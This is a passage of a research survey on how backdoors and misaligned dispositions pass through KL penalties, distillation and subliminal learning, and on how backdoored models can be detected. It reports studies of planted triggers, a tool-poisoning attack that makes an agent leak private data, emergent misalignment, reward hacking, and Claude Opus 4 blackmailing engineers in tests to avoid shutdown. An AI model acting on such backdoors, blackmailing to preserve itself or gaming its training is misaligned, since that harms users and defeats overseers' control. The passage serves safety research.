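In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) took pairs of prompts that differed only in the trigger, averaged the teacher's log-probabilities for the two, and trained the student toward this average on both. The student then behaved almost the same with and without the trigger in all four teacher–student pairs. Randomly swapping the triggered and clean signals for half of the prompt pairs also weakened the backdoor, and sometimes reversed it.

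This is strong evidence that the KL pull causes the transfer. The intervention keeps the triggered prompts in the training data and removes only the teacher's different response to them, so unusual prompts alone can't explain the damage to the student's safety.

The student doesn't need to produce harmful text during training either. When the researchers deleted every harmful response before the teacher could score it, the student still acquired the backdoor. Even when scoring a harmless response, a backdoored teacher assigns extra probability to harmful alternatives, and a KL over the full vocabulary includes those probabilities.

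Fu and colleagues also compared on-policy distillation with three methods that use a fixed set of responses written by the teacher. Both models had 3B parameters, and 2% of the prompts contained the trigger. The figures are averages with standard deviations.

| Method | Text used in training | Success with trigger | Same behaviour without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, on-policy | Student's, updated throughout | 89% ± 9 | 16% ± 14 |
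| Reverse KL, offline | Teacher's, fixed | 53% ± 3 | 17% ± 13 |
| Forward KL, offline | Teacher's, fixed | 62% ± 8 | 8% ± 3 |
| Imitating the text | Teacher's, fixed | 57% ± 10 | 7% ± 3 |

The student learned the backdoor best from its own text, which is surprising because that text initially lacked the harmful responses found in the teacher's. But experiments with images show that on-policy distillation does not always transfer backdoors more easily.

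### Thresholds, KL direction and whose text is used

*As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied models that describe images. The backdoor makes a model refuse to describe a picture that has a faint texture in one corner. In each of six teacher–student pairs, the student did not learn the backdoor when few of the training images contained the texture, but learned it almost completely when slightly more did. For Qwen2.5-VL models with 7B parameters, the backdoor's success rate after 400 steps was zero when up to 5% of the images had the texture, 67% at 7.5% and nearly 100% at 10%. The 67% is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 58 percentage points, which fits two runs near 100% and one at zero.

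The reverse KL pull, p(1−p)(ℓ_T − ℓ), helps explain this pattern. Here p is the student's probability of the bad response, and ℓ and ℓ_T are the log-odds of the student and the teacher. A backdoored policy that tries to leave its reference starts with p close to 1. A clean student starts with p close to 0, so the pull is tiny even though the gap ℓ_T − ℓ is large. The visual study derives an approximate amount of training needed to get the backdoor started:

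1 / (p₀(ℓ_T − ℓ₀))

where p₀ and ℓ₀ are the student's starting values. For a teacher that gives the bad response 99% of the time, this comes to about 87 units if the student starts at 1 in 1,000, and about 54,000 if it starts at 1 in a million. Once the bad response becomes more common, the pull grows and the student's own text contains more refusals for the teacher to reinforce, so the rest of the change happens quickly.

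*ErrOPD* (2026) reports a case where training never got past this stage. Its teacher replaced an identifier in a list with a specific wrong string in 18.5% of samples. The student initially gave the first wrong token a log-probability of −26.2, or about 4 in a trillion. After 42 steps, reverse KL on the student's text had lowered this by 1.3 nats, while forward KL had raised it by 22.4 nats. With forward KL, the student wrote something other than a real identifier in 12.3% of samples, though it never reproduced the teacher's exact string. This fits the theory, since the forward KL gradient doesn't vanish when the student's probability is small.

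The visual study also compared both directions on fixed text. Forward KL transferred the backdoor more strongly than reverse KL on text from the teacher. On text from the student, reverse KL was ahead after 200 steps when 12.5% or 15% of the images were triggered, but by step 500 forward KL could reach a 90% success rate with a smaller share of triggered images. The source of the text mattered little for forward KL but a good deal for reverse KL. Reverse KL's early lead is hard to explain with the simple formula, which treats each response as a single choice and ignores how different prompts affect the same weights.

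Training on newly written responses mainly affects how soon the backdoor appears. With 10% triggered images, a 3B student that kept writing new responses reached 74% after 400 steps, while one that reused its initial responses was at 0.4%. After 800 steps, both were above 98%. A policy can therefore learn the bad behaviour from a KL term even if it doesn't keep producing that behaviour.

### Transfer without the trigger

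In one version of the visual experiment, none of the student's training images contained the trigger, but the student still learned to refuse 73% of triggered images and only 5% of clean ones. The researchers had prepared the teacher so that a different texture, spread over the whole image, raised its probability of refusing while it still answered normally. They suspect ordinary photographs partly resemble this texture and so expose a little of the backdoor, but say the mechanism is unclear. This is a special case because they designed the teacher to reveal the backdoor on inputs that resemble the trigger.

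A more general possibility comes from subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data unrelated to that trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues first described the effect in 2025. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts, they told a teacher to have a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. A student trained on those numbers sometimes acquired the obsession. They found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a 7B Qwen model.

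They showed the same thing in a very small network, as *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes. The teacher and the student started with the same random weights, and the teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. Both also had spare outputs that played no part in this task. The student then learned to copy only the teacher's spare outputs, on images of random noise. It could then recognise digits without having seen a digit or a label.

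Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students and teachers that share their initial weights. The argument is short when the student minimises a KL divergence. Let Δ be the small change in weights that produced the teacher. The divergence between student and teacher is then about ½ · ΔᵀFΔ, with the sensitivity matrix F now averaged over the distillation prompts. One gradient step with learning rate η moves the student's weights by ηFΔ, and the overlap of this step with the teacher's change is

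Δ · (ηFΔ) = η · ΔᵀFΔ ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative because a KL divergence can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. If the teacher came from one small gradient step toward a preference for owls, then to a first approximation the student's step also increases its preference for owls or leaves it unchanged.

The theorem does not show that a backdoor would transfer from teacher to student. The overlap is zero if the teacher's change has no effect on its outputs for the distillation prompts, so a backdoor that alters nothing unless the trigger is present would not transfer on ordinary prompts. The theorem also covers the teacher's change as a whole, so one part of it, such as a backdoor, might not transfer. It applies only to a single small step near the starting point that the two models share.

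In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested how much the transfer depends on the information in the teacher's outputs. In their non-quantum experiments, they trained small networks to recognise both digits and clothing, then taught the teacher to swap the labels of two kinds of clothing. The student copied only the teacher's outputs for digits. In a narrow network without convolutions, the student made the swap about 41% as often as the teacher, but in two convolutional networks it hardly ever made the swap. Copying the teacher's spare outputs on noise worked much better, though less well when the teacher had moved far from its initial weights.

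*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence that a language model's backdoor can be transferred this way. Its 9B teachers answered in French when a prompt contained a female name, and otherwise in English. Three students from the same original model learned to match the teachers' probabilities on 90,000 number sequences that contained no names or French. The students then answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names (ranging from 15% to 39% across students) and 0% of the others, compared with 95.5% and 0% for the teachers.

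So a backdoor can transfer without its trigger appearing in training, but this transfer was partial and the conditions favoured it. The researchers trained the students with forward KL on the teacher's text and kept the half of the sequences most characteristic of the teacher. When a student trained only on the numbers the teacher output, without its probabilities, the backdoor first appeared after about 3.4 million training examples and peaked at 17%.

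Subliminal learning also fails in several situations. Dubiński and colleagues could not transfer a letter-counting skill between two unrelated models, and they note that Cloud and colleagues could not pass the owl preference from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the teacher's text also destroys the signal.

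However, shared initial weights are not essential. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used on-policy distillation with reverse KL to transfer a preference for bears. The students continued ordinary web text, and the researchers removed any text that mentioned bears. The preference transferred between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This may be partly because the teacher's inflated probability for "bear" enters the loss even when the word never appears in the text. In a related experiment that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer.

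These experiments don't test whether a KL penalty would transfer a backdoor without using its trigger. Dubiński and colleagues transferred a backdoor without its trigger, but they used forward KL on the teacher's text. Tang and colleagues used reverse KL on the student's text, as a KL penalty would, but they transferred a preference that has no trigger.

### What carries over to an ordinary KL penalty

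A KL penalty pulls a policy toward its reference as distillation pulls a student toward its teacher. The distillation results show that this pull can change a real network's behaviour on triggered prompts while its ordinary behaviour looks better than before. But a penalty usually has a smaller effect because it differs from distillation in three ways.

Unlike distillation, reinforcement learning has a reward that can discourage the bad behaviour. If the teacher gives bad responses 99% of the time, perfect distillation keeps that rate. With a reverse KL penalty toward the same model, a KL coefficient of 0.1 and a reward 1 higher for good responses, the optimal policy gives bad responses only about 0.45% of the time. If good and bad responses earn equal rewards, both methods have the same optimum.

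A reward model can also be a source of hidden traits. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in 17 of 48 experimental designs, students trained with GRPO acquired a trait from the model that judged their responses, even though they received only its scores and none of its text. If the judge comes from the same doubtful source as the reference, setting the KL coefficient to zero would not prevent this transfer.

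The coefficient also affects how quickly the student learns the backdoor. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the 3B student, trained only to match the teacher, learned most of the backdoor from eight passes over 30 triggered prompts, or 240 encounters. With a coefficient of 0.001 and a neutral reward, each encounter would move the student toward the teacher a thousandth as strongly. If these effects simply added up, the same change would take 240,000 encounters.

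The starting point also differs. A policy usually begins as a copy of its reference, so the two initially match and the policy already has any backdoor the penalty could transfer. As training moves the policy's weights by δ, the penalty pulls them back by about βFδ per unit of learning rate, which is the mechanism in the subliminal learning theorem. Even if the training prompts lack the trigger, this pull could restore parts of a backdoor, provided that losing those parts also changed ordinary answers. The transfer through number sequences makes this indirect effect more plausible. But those students acquired only about a quarter of the backdoor even though matching the teacher was their only objective, so the effect is probably weak when the coefficient is small.

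Distillation is a closer comparison when the policy and the reference differ from the start. This happens when a developer removes a backdoor from the starting model but keeps the old model as the reference, or ends a training run by distilling from someone else's model. If the developer removes the backdoor thoroughly, the policy behaves well at the start, and under reverse KL the penalty takes much longer to bring the backdoor back. This delay is far shorter if the probability of the bad response after removal is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in a million.

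## Do harmful tendencies that nobody planted persist in the same way?

Like backdoors, harmful tendencies that nobody planted can survive later training, especially in situations that the training doesn't cover. But they are usually easier to reduce because they also appear on ordinary prompts, where the reward can penalize them. Researchers have found that a KL penalty toward a well-behaved model limits how far harmful training corrupts the policy. A penalty toward a misaligned model would probably limit how far good training repairs the policy, but this is an inference from that finding.

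### The reference as a mixture of two patterns

Unlike a backdoor, a hidden disposition may appear at a low rate on many ordinary prompts and at a higher rate in certain situations. For example, a model that works both as a chat assistant and as an agent handling a company's email might deceive people to reach a goal on 2% of chat prompts and 20% of email tasks.

We can model this reference as a mixture of a good pattern of behaviour, G, and a bad one, B:

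π_ref(y|x) = (1 − w(x)) · G(y|x) + w(x) · B(y|x)

The weight of the bad pattern, w(x), depends on the context x. With a backdoor, w is close to 1 when the trigger is present and close to 0 otherwise. With a disposition, w varies more gradually. Using only two patterns is a simplification. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a model can't predict text well by imitating one author at a time, because what people write depends on the world around them.

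The exact solution for penalised training multiplies the probability of every response by exp(r/β), whichever pattern it came from. The optimum is therefore still a mixture, with new odds:

odds of bad to good pattern at the optimum = w/(1−w) · M_B/M_G

Here M_B is the average of exp(r/β) over the bad pattern's responses, and M_G is the same average over the good pattern's responses. If every bad-pattern response receives Δ less reward than every good-pattern response, M_B/M_G equals exp(−Δ/β), which gives the odds formula for a backdoor.

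But a deceptive model doesn't lie in every answer. Suppose the bad pattern produces a harmful response only 30% of the time and otherwise matches the good pattern exactly. With Δ = 1 and β = 0.1, the harmful responses almost disappear, but M_B/M_G is about 0.7, so the odds of the bad pattern fall by only 30%. The responses it still produces on that prompt are almost all harmless. The pattern's survival matters only if the network also uses it on other prompts, and the formula does not determine whether it does.

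When the reward does separate the two patterns, the penalty protects a rare tendency much less than a strong backdoor. Removing a behaviour that appears 2% of the time requires a KL divergence of ln(1/0.98), or about 0.02 nats, compared with 4.6 nats for the backdoor that appeared 99% of the time. At β = 0.1, removing the rare behaviour adds a penalty of 0.002 and raises the average reward by 0.02. Good responses to reinforce are also easy to sample, although only about 15% of groups of eight would contain a bad response to compare them with.

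The reward may instead favour the bad pattern, for instance because raters enjoy flattery. The penalty toward a mostly good reference then limits how much the pattern grows. If flattering answers earn 0.2 more reward, a 2% rate of flattery rises to 13% at β = 0.1 and to 53% at β = 0.05.

### A context that training never visits

Suppose a developer trains the model only on chat prompts, with β = 0.1 and a reward that always scores the bad pattern 1 point below the other. At the optimum, the bad pattern's share in chat falls from 2% to about one in a million. The objective contains no email tasks, so the effect of this training on the model's behavior in email depends on how the network stores the tendency.

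We can write the log-odds of the bad pattern as the sum of a part shared by all contexts and a part specific to each. Training lowers the log-odds in chat by 10 nats by changing either part or both. If the whole change is in the shared part, the rate on email tasks falls from 20% to 0.001%. The rate falls to 0.17% if half the change is shared and to 3.3% if a fifth is shared. It stays at 20% if none is shared.

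All four cases look the same in training. Test results can also be misleading. If 1% of the test prompts are email tasks, the overall rate falls from 2.2% to 0.2% even when the email tasks haven't improved.

Something similar seems to have happened to Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In tests using fictional dilemmas, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers up to 96% of the time to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* concludes that this behaviour came largely from the pretrained model and that post-training had not discouraged it enough. Nearly all the alignment training had been chat without software tools, whereas the tests gave the model tools and left it to act. When researchers ran a smaller version of that post-training on a smaller model, the misalignment rate fell only slightly and soon levelled off.

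*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer account of the same research, adds that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Safety training had apparently tied some of the good behaviour to the character called Claude. In the mixture model, the name is part of the context, so changing it changes w(x).

### Tendencies that come from pretraining

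Kutasov and colleagues suspect that models learn how an AI is likely to behave partly from science fiction. To test this, they trained a base model on 14 million tokens of new stories about well-behaved AIs, then gave it the same generic chat training as a comparison model. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less often than the comparison model in tests of blackmail and other scenarios, even though the stories weren't about those scenarios.

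In a larger experiment, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Pretraining*) pretrained four 6.9B-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. They asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most text about AI lowered this rate to 31%, while adding synthetic documents about misaligned AIs raised it to 51%. Adding documents about AIs that behave well, at about 1% of the training text, lowered it to 9%. On questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the documents about well-behaved AIs lowered the rate from 40% to 6%.

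Guessing between two options would give 50%, so the 45% and 51% figures don't show a strong bad tendency. The 9% figure is much clearer evidence that pretraining text can shape a disposition, in this case a good one.

The difference outlasted post-training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 pairs. Afterward, when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model with good examples did so 9% of the time. SFT has no reference model, so the difference persisted without one through at least that stage. The post-training had little chance to erase the difference, because its safety examples were mostly about misuse and toxic content, while the test was about deception and power-seeking. The experiment included no reinforcement learning and only one run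 of each kind.

In one exception, the model that had read extra documents about misaligned AIs started out worse than the ordinary model but did better after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing a behaviour clearly in pretraining may make that behaviour easier to target in later training.

Text about AI can also raise misalignment later in training. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four models on about 70,000 documents that describe ways of cheating on coding tests. Two of the four became significantly more misaligned before any reinforcement learning.

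### Emergent misalignment and the persona features

Emergent misalignment is more evidence that bad patterns exist before post-training. It occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the same effect after fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects.

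To look for the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They trained it on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data and looked for features that became more active after the harmful fine-tuning. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona", normally activates on quotations from morally dubious characters. Boosting it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models made them better behaved.

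One proposed explanation for broad misalignment after harmful fine-tuning is that the model learns many personas in pretraining and the fine-tuning amplifies a bad one, because that persona makes the bad examples more likely. Reinforcement learning also made OpenAI's o3-mini broadly misaligned when a grader rewarded inaccurate answers. A single score carries little information about how to be bad in general, so the model had probably learned the broader pattern already.

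GPT-4o may still have had only a weak tendency to behave badly before the fine-tuning. A model trained on many novels can represent a villain, but w(x) may be close to zero on ordinary prompts until fine-tuning raises it.

Safety training in the starting model mattered more for reinforcement learning than for SFT. Under the same kind of reward, a version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the standard version, whereas SFT affected GPT-4o about equally in both cases. This fits the mixture formula, in which the odds after training are proportional to the odds in the reference.

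Emergent misalignment can also be easy to reverse. Training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code lowered its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and training it on a similar number of good health answers lowered the rate to 0.5%. Many of the backdoors in earlier experiments survived training on thousands of clean examples. But the comparison is uneven, because the misalignment tests used ordinary questions, while the backdoor tests included the trigger.

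### A penalty toward a well-behaved model

The most direct test of how a KL penalty affects dispositions is to train a good model toward bad behavior with the penalty in place. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned a 7B Qwen model on 5,400 examples of insecure code or of subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. They added a KL penalty, weighted by λ, toward the original model, which they presumed to be aligned. The table shows how often the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers to general questions outside those subjects.

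| Training data | No penalty | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.03 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 23.5% | 18.4% | 3.0% | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 15.4% | 10.3% | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Security | 26.3% | 19.6% | 13.8% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0% |

At λ = 0.1, the penalty prevented about 90% of the increase in general misalignment. Results were similar for a 32B model trained on harmful advice, where 35% to 41% of answers to general questions were misaligned without a penalty and 3% to 6% were with λ = 0.1. Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern is consistent across the datasets.

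Kaczér and colleagues computed the penalty only on the harmful training examples, so it must have affected answers to the general questions indirectly, through shared weights. This is better evidence for an indirect effect than Chen and colleagues' experiments on general skills, because training did a lot of damage here and the penalty limited it, whereas those skills changed little even without a penalty. The coefficients aren't directly comparable with those in reinforcement learning, though, because λ balances the penalty against the loss for imitating examples instead of against a reward.

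The penalty reduced the narrow behaviour less than the general one. At λ = 0.1, harmful answers to medical questions fell from 52% to 36%, and insecure answers to coding questions from 52% to 26%. At λ = 0.3, both were below 8%. Penalising the distance between the trained model's internal activations and the original model's made almost no difference.

The penalty can also hinder harmless learning. In one task, the model had to do arithmetic with the usual symbols reassigned, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on these problems, but with λ = 0.1 accuracy stayed at 0% to 1%, no better than before training. The penalty did not reduce accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of: accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. When a 3B model learned grade-school mathematics with GRPO,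 a coefficient of 0.1 lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 87.7%. A coefficient of 1 lowered it to 61.3%, below the untrained model's 66.3%.

Smaller coefficients may provide little protection in reinforcement learning. Golechha and colleagues trained models on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating, with KL coefficients of 0, 0.005 and 0.02. At each coefficient, most runs learned to cheat. For a 7B Olmo model, the average misalignment score was 4.0% without a penalty and 4.3% with a coefficient of 0.02. Misalignment was inconsistent across their models, so this is weak evidence about the penalty, but a coefficient of this size did not appear to help.

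### If the reference were the misaligned model

Suppose a developer takes one of the misaligned models, which gives bad answers to 25% of general questions, and trains it on good medical advice with a KL penalty toward the misaligned model. If the penalty worked equally well in this direction, λ = 0.1 would prevent about 90% of the improvement, and the rate of bad answers would fall only to about 22.5%.

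It is reasonable to expect some effect of this kind, because the penalty doesn't distinguish good behaviour from bad. If it limits the side effects of harmful training, it should also limit the helpful side effects of good training.

However, the two directions might not be equally difficult. Wang and colleagues needed only about 120 examples to realign a misaligned model, perhaps because the brief harmful training had left most of its original good behaviour intact. If the repair requires only a small change in the answers to training prompts, the penalty won't impede it much. A tendency from pretraining might be harder to correct than one researchers added with a few thousand examples. Kaczér and colleagues did not test a misaligned reference model, which could settle the matter.

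A simple test would be to repeat the repair with penalties of different sizes toward the misaligned model. If larger penalties meant the model needed many more good examples, the inference would be right. If the number of examples needed barely changed, the penalty would be a much smaller concern for this kind of misalignment.

### Misalignment that remains only in certain contexts

A KL penalty can also confine bad behaviour to one context. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes models trained to give bad medical advice, with a KL penalty that kept their answers to general questions normal. A related paper, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, found that general misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution than narrow misalignment. According to Kaczér and colleagues, the misalignment spreads again after a little more training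 without the penalty.

Mixing in good data can have a similar result without a KL penalty. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful answers. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned, but 25% were when they told it to format its answer as a Python string. With 20% insecure code, the rate under that instruction was still 22%.

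The cue can also be an everyday topic. In another experiment, the researchers used training data that was 20% recipes for poisonous fish dishes and 80% ordinary recipes. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. This resembles a backdoor, except that nobody chose the trigger and the bad behaviour is broader than anything in the training examples.

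Training on good data after the harmful data reduced misalignment much more than mixing the two. Dubiński and colleagues first trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless answers. With the Python instruction, only about ten of its 2,400 test answers (0.41%) were misaligned, though this was about ten times the rate without the instruction. In Betley and colleagues' original experiments, coding cues had raised the rate from 20% to 65%. The comparison is loose because the prompts differed, but the later training appears to have removed nearly all of the misalignment, even in the context where it was strongest.

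Inoculation prompting, another way to limit emergent misalignment, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad examples seem acceptable, so that the model connects the behaviour with the instruction instead of adopting it generally. Dubiński and colleagues found that this often prevented misalignment on ordinary prompts but left it in place when the instruction returned. After GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions in this way, 21.6% of its answers to general questions were misaligned under the training instruction. Using GPT-4.1's own responses as the training text lowered the rate to 11.6%. This suggests that reinforcement learning, which also trains on the model's own responses, may leave less conditional misalignment, but the experiment used SFT.

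Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that mixing in clean data can even strengthen the effect. They trained an 8B Qwen model on examples of gaming the stated evaluation criterion, under an instruction that its only goal was to pass the grading script. The model trained on these examples alone gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions under that instruction, about the same as the untrained model. They then replaced 80% of the examples with clean answers under a normal instruction, keeping the total at 970. The rate under the grading instruction rose to 15.7%, while the rate under the normal instruction did not change.

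Their explanation is a simple regression, in which a model has to decide whether the task or the instruction is responsible for the bad behaviour. In the bad examples, the two always occur together. Suppose, for illustration, that the task is three times as strong a signal as the instruction, with weights a and b:

3a + b = 1

Training biased toward small weights minimises a² + b², which gives a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. The task then accounts for 0.9 of the behaviour and the instruction for 0.1, so the instruction has little effect on unrelated questions. Clean examples contain the task without the instruction or the bad behaviour, which adds the condition 3a = 0. With that condition, b must equal 1, so the instruction accounts for all of the behaviour.

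The same effect appeared with harmless traits. When the researchers trained the Qwen model on 600 outdated bird names given to a user called Michael, it adopted a 19th-century persona in about 8% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 modern bird names for other users raised this to 72%. In both experiments, the model learned when to show the trait from the contrast between clean and unusual examples. Good data doesn't always improve a model's behaviour in every context, and the result can depend on which contexts the data contrasts.

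### Alignment training that carries over

Kutasov and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that training can reduce a bad disposition in contexts the training data doesn't cover. They began with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of their tests for blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes. Training it on about 10,000 scenarios very similar to these tests, in which the AI behaved well, lowered the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the good responses also discussed the reasons for acting well, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

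They achieved about the same result with only 3 million tokens of quite different data, compared with 85 million for the similar scenarios. In the new data, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, with no tools and no danger to itself. After training on this data, the model behaved much better when it faced such dilemmas as an agent. The quality of the advice was crucial. The misalignment rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

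In the mixture model, this training seems to have changed the part of the tendency that all contexts share. Training on the right action in one kind of scenario may change only the response to that scenario, while explaining why the action is right gives the model reasons it can apply in other scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits this account. It was trained on scenarios similar to the tests, and its blackmail rate was near zero, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on scenarios similar to the tests.

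Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about good AIs also lowered the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%. Adding descriptions of tools to chat exercises that didn't require them made behaviour in the agent tests improve faster during reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover a limited set of situations and can't rule out harmful behaviour in others.

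They also tested whether the improvements lasted by applying reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness to four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had additional training on the constitution. The versions that started out better aligned stayed better aligned throughout. A good disposition in the starting model can therefore persist through later training too, and the starting weights could explain this without a KL penalty.

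## Can anyone tell whether a reference model is clean?

No existing check can prove that a reference model is clean, though several can show that one isn't. A scanner that Microsoft researchers published in 2026 found 41 of the 47 backdoored models in its tests and raised no false alarms. But a clean scan is weaker evidence than these results suggest, because an attacker may have planted a kind of backdoor that the scanner doesn't look for, or one that becomes active only after further training.

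### Building on other companies' weights

Composer 2, a coding agent from the software company Cursor, starts from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company chose Kimi K2.5 after comparing it with DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5 on knowledge of coding, keeping track of changes to a file, and predicting Cursor's own code. Kimi K2.5 scored best only on coding knowledge, but it also ran efficiently on Cursor's infrastructure. The report mentions no test for backdoors, although Cursor may have run some without publishing them.

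Cursor then trained the model further on code and applied reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. It estimated the divergence with the plain log-ratio because the K3 estimate becomes very noisy when the two models are far apart. The report doesn't name the reference model or give the penalty's coefficient. If the reference descends from Kimi K2.5, any backdoor from the original supplier could be in both the starting weights and the reference.

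Customers may not know whose weights they are using. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot's statement confirming its model's role in Cursor's Composer 2, made in response to reports about it. Composer 2.5 uses the same Kimi checkpoint, though Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. Few developers can afford to do that. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that the high cost of training encourages people to share and reuse models, so one compromised model could affect many users.

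### Insecure code on sensitive topics

Some evidence suggests that a widely used open-weight model behaves worse in certain contexts. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes tests of the full DeepSeek-R1 model without any filters from DeepSeek's app. The researchers gave it 50 coding tasks and varied a phrase about who the code was for. With no such phrase, 19% of the responses contained vulnerable code, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

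Some of this could be chance. CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of phrases with 250 responses each, and about six would pass the usual 5% significance test even if the phrases had no effect. The Tibet figure alone is not conclusive, but the pattern across related topics is harder to attribute to chance. Another language model graded the code and was 91% accurate on 85 responses that a person also graded.

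Even if the effect is real, it may not be a planted backdoor. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training to follow Chinese content rules may have taught the model to associate these topics with negative traits, which would be a form of emergent misalignment, but it did not have enough information to determine the cause. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning. Those refusals look more like deliberate content control than the insecure code does.

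A tendency like this is hard to find because it only changes how often something happens. Someone who suspected one phrase would need about 410 responses with it and 410 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%. Without a particular suspicion, they would have to repeat this test for every topic that might matter.

The effect may also pass to other models. CrowdStrike tested a 70B model trained on R1's responses, and it often showed stronger biases than R1 did.

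### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Benchmarks don't contain the trigger, so they miss a well-made backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues simulated an attacker who controls a software tool that a teacher agent uses while recording training examples. They trained a 7B customer-service agent on the recordings, 5% of which the attacker had corrupted. Training raised the share of tasks it completed from 23% to 44%, but the agent also leaked private data in every triggered test. A developer who compared only the task scores would prefer the backdoored agent to the original.

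Guessing the trigger is infeasible if the model responds only to the exact string. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers, and trying them all at a million per second would take around a billion years.

In practice, many backdoors also respond to inputs close to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models that repeat a hostile sentence after a five-token trigger. In a 270-million-parameter model, a single token from the trigger produced the sentence about half the time. An 8B Llama model usually required three or more tokens. A search can therefore succeed without recovering the whole trigger, but it still needs a starting point.

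### Comparing a model with an earlier version

If a developer has a clean earlier version of the suspect model, comparing the two may reveal what the supplier added. Boisvert and colleagues tested one such method, Watch the Weights. It subtracts the earlier weights from the later ones and finds the main directions of change. It then measures how strongly ordinary inputs activate those directions and flags any task that falls outside the normal range.

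The method caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks. If one customer-service task in 1,000 were an attack, it would flag about 970 tasks to catch that one. Boisvert and colleagues blame the examples used to define the normal range. For the customer-service agent, these mostly showed general tool use, so ordinary airline requests looked unusual. Better examples might help, but the web agent's examples already came from the same environment as its tests. These are error rates for individual tasks, so they don't measure how well weight comparison separates backdoored models from clean ones.

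*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a more direct method, which scores every token in the vocabulary from the fine-tuned weights, without running the model. The highest-scoring token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two models with fewer than 400 million parameters. This is a strong result, though 14 successes out of 14 are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 81%.

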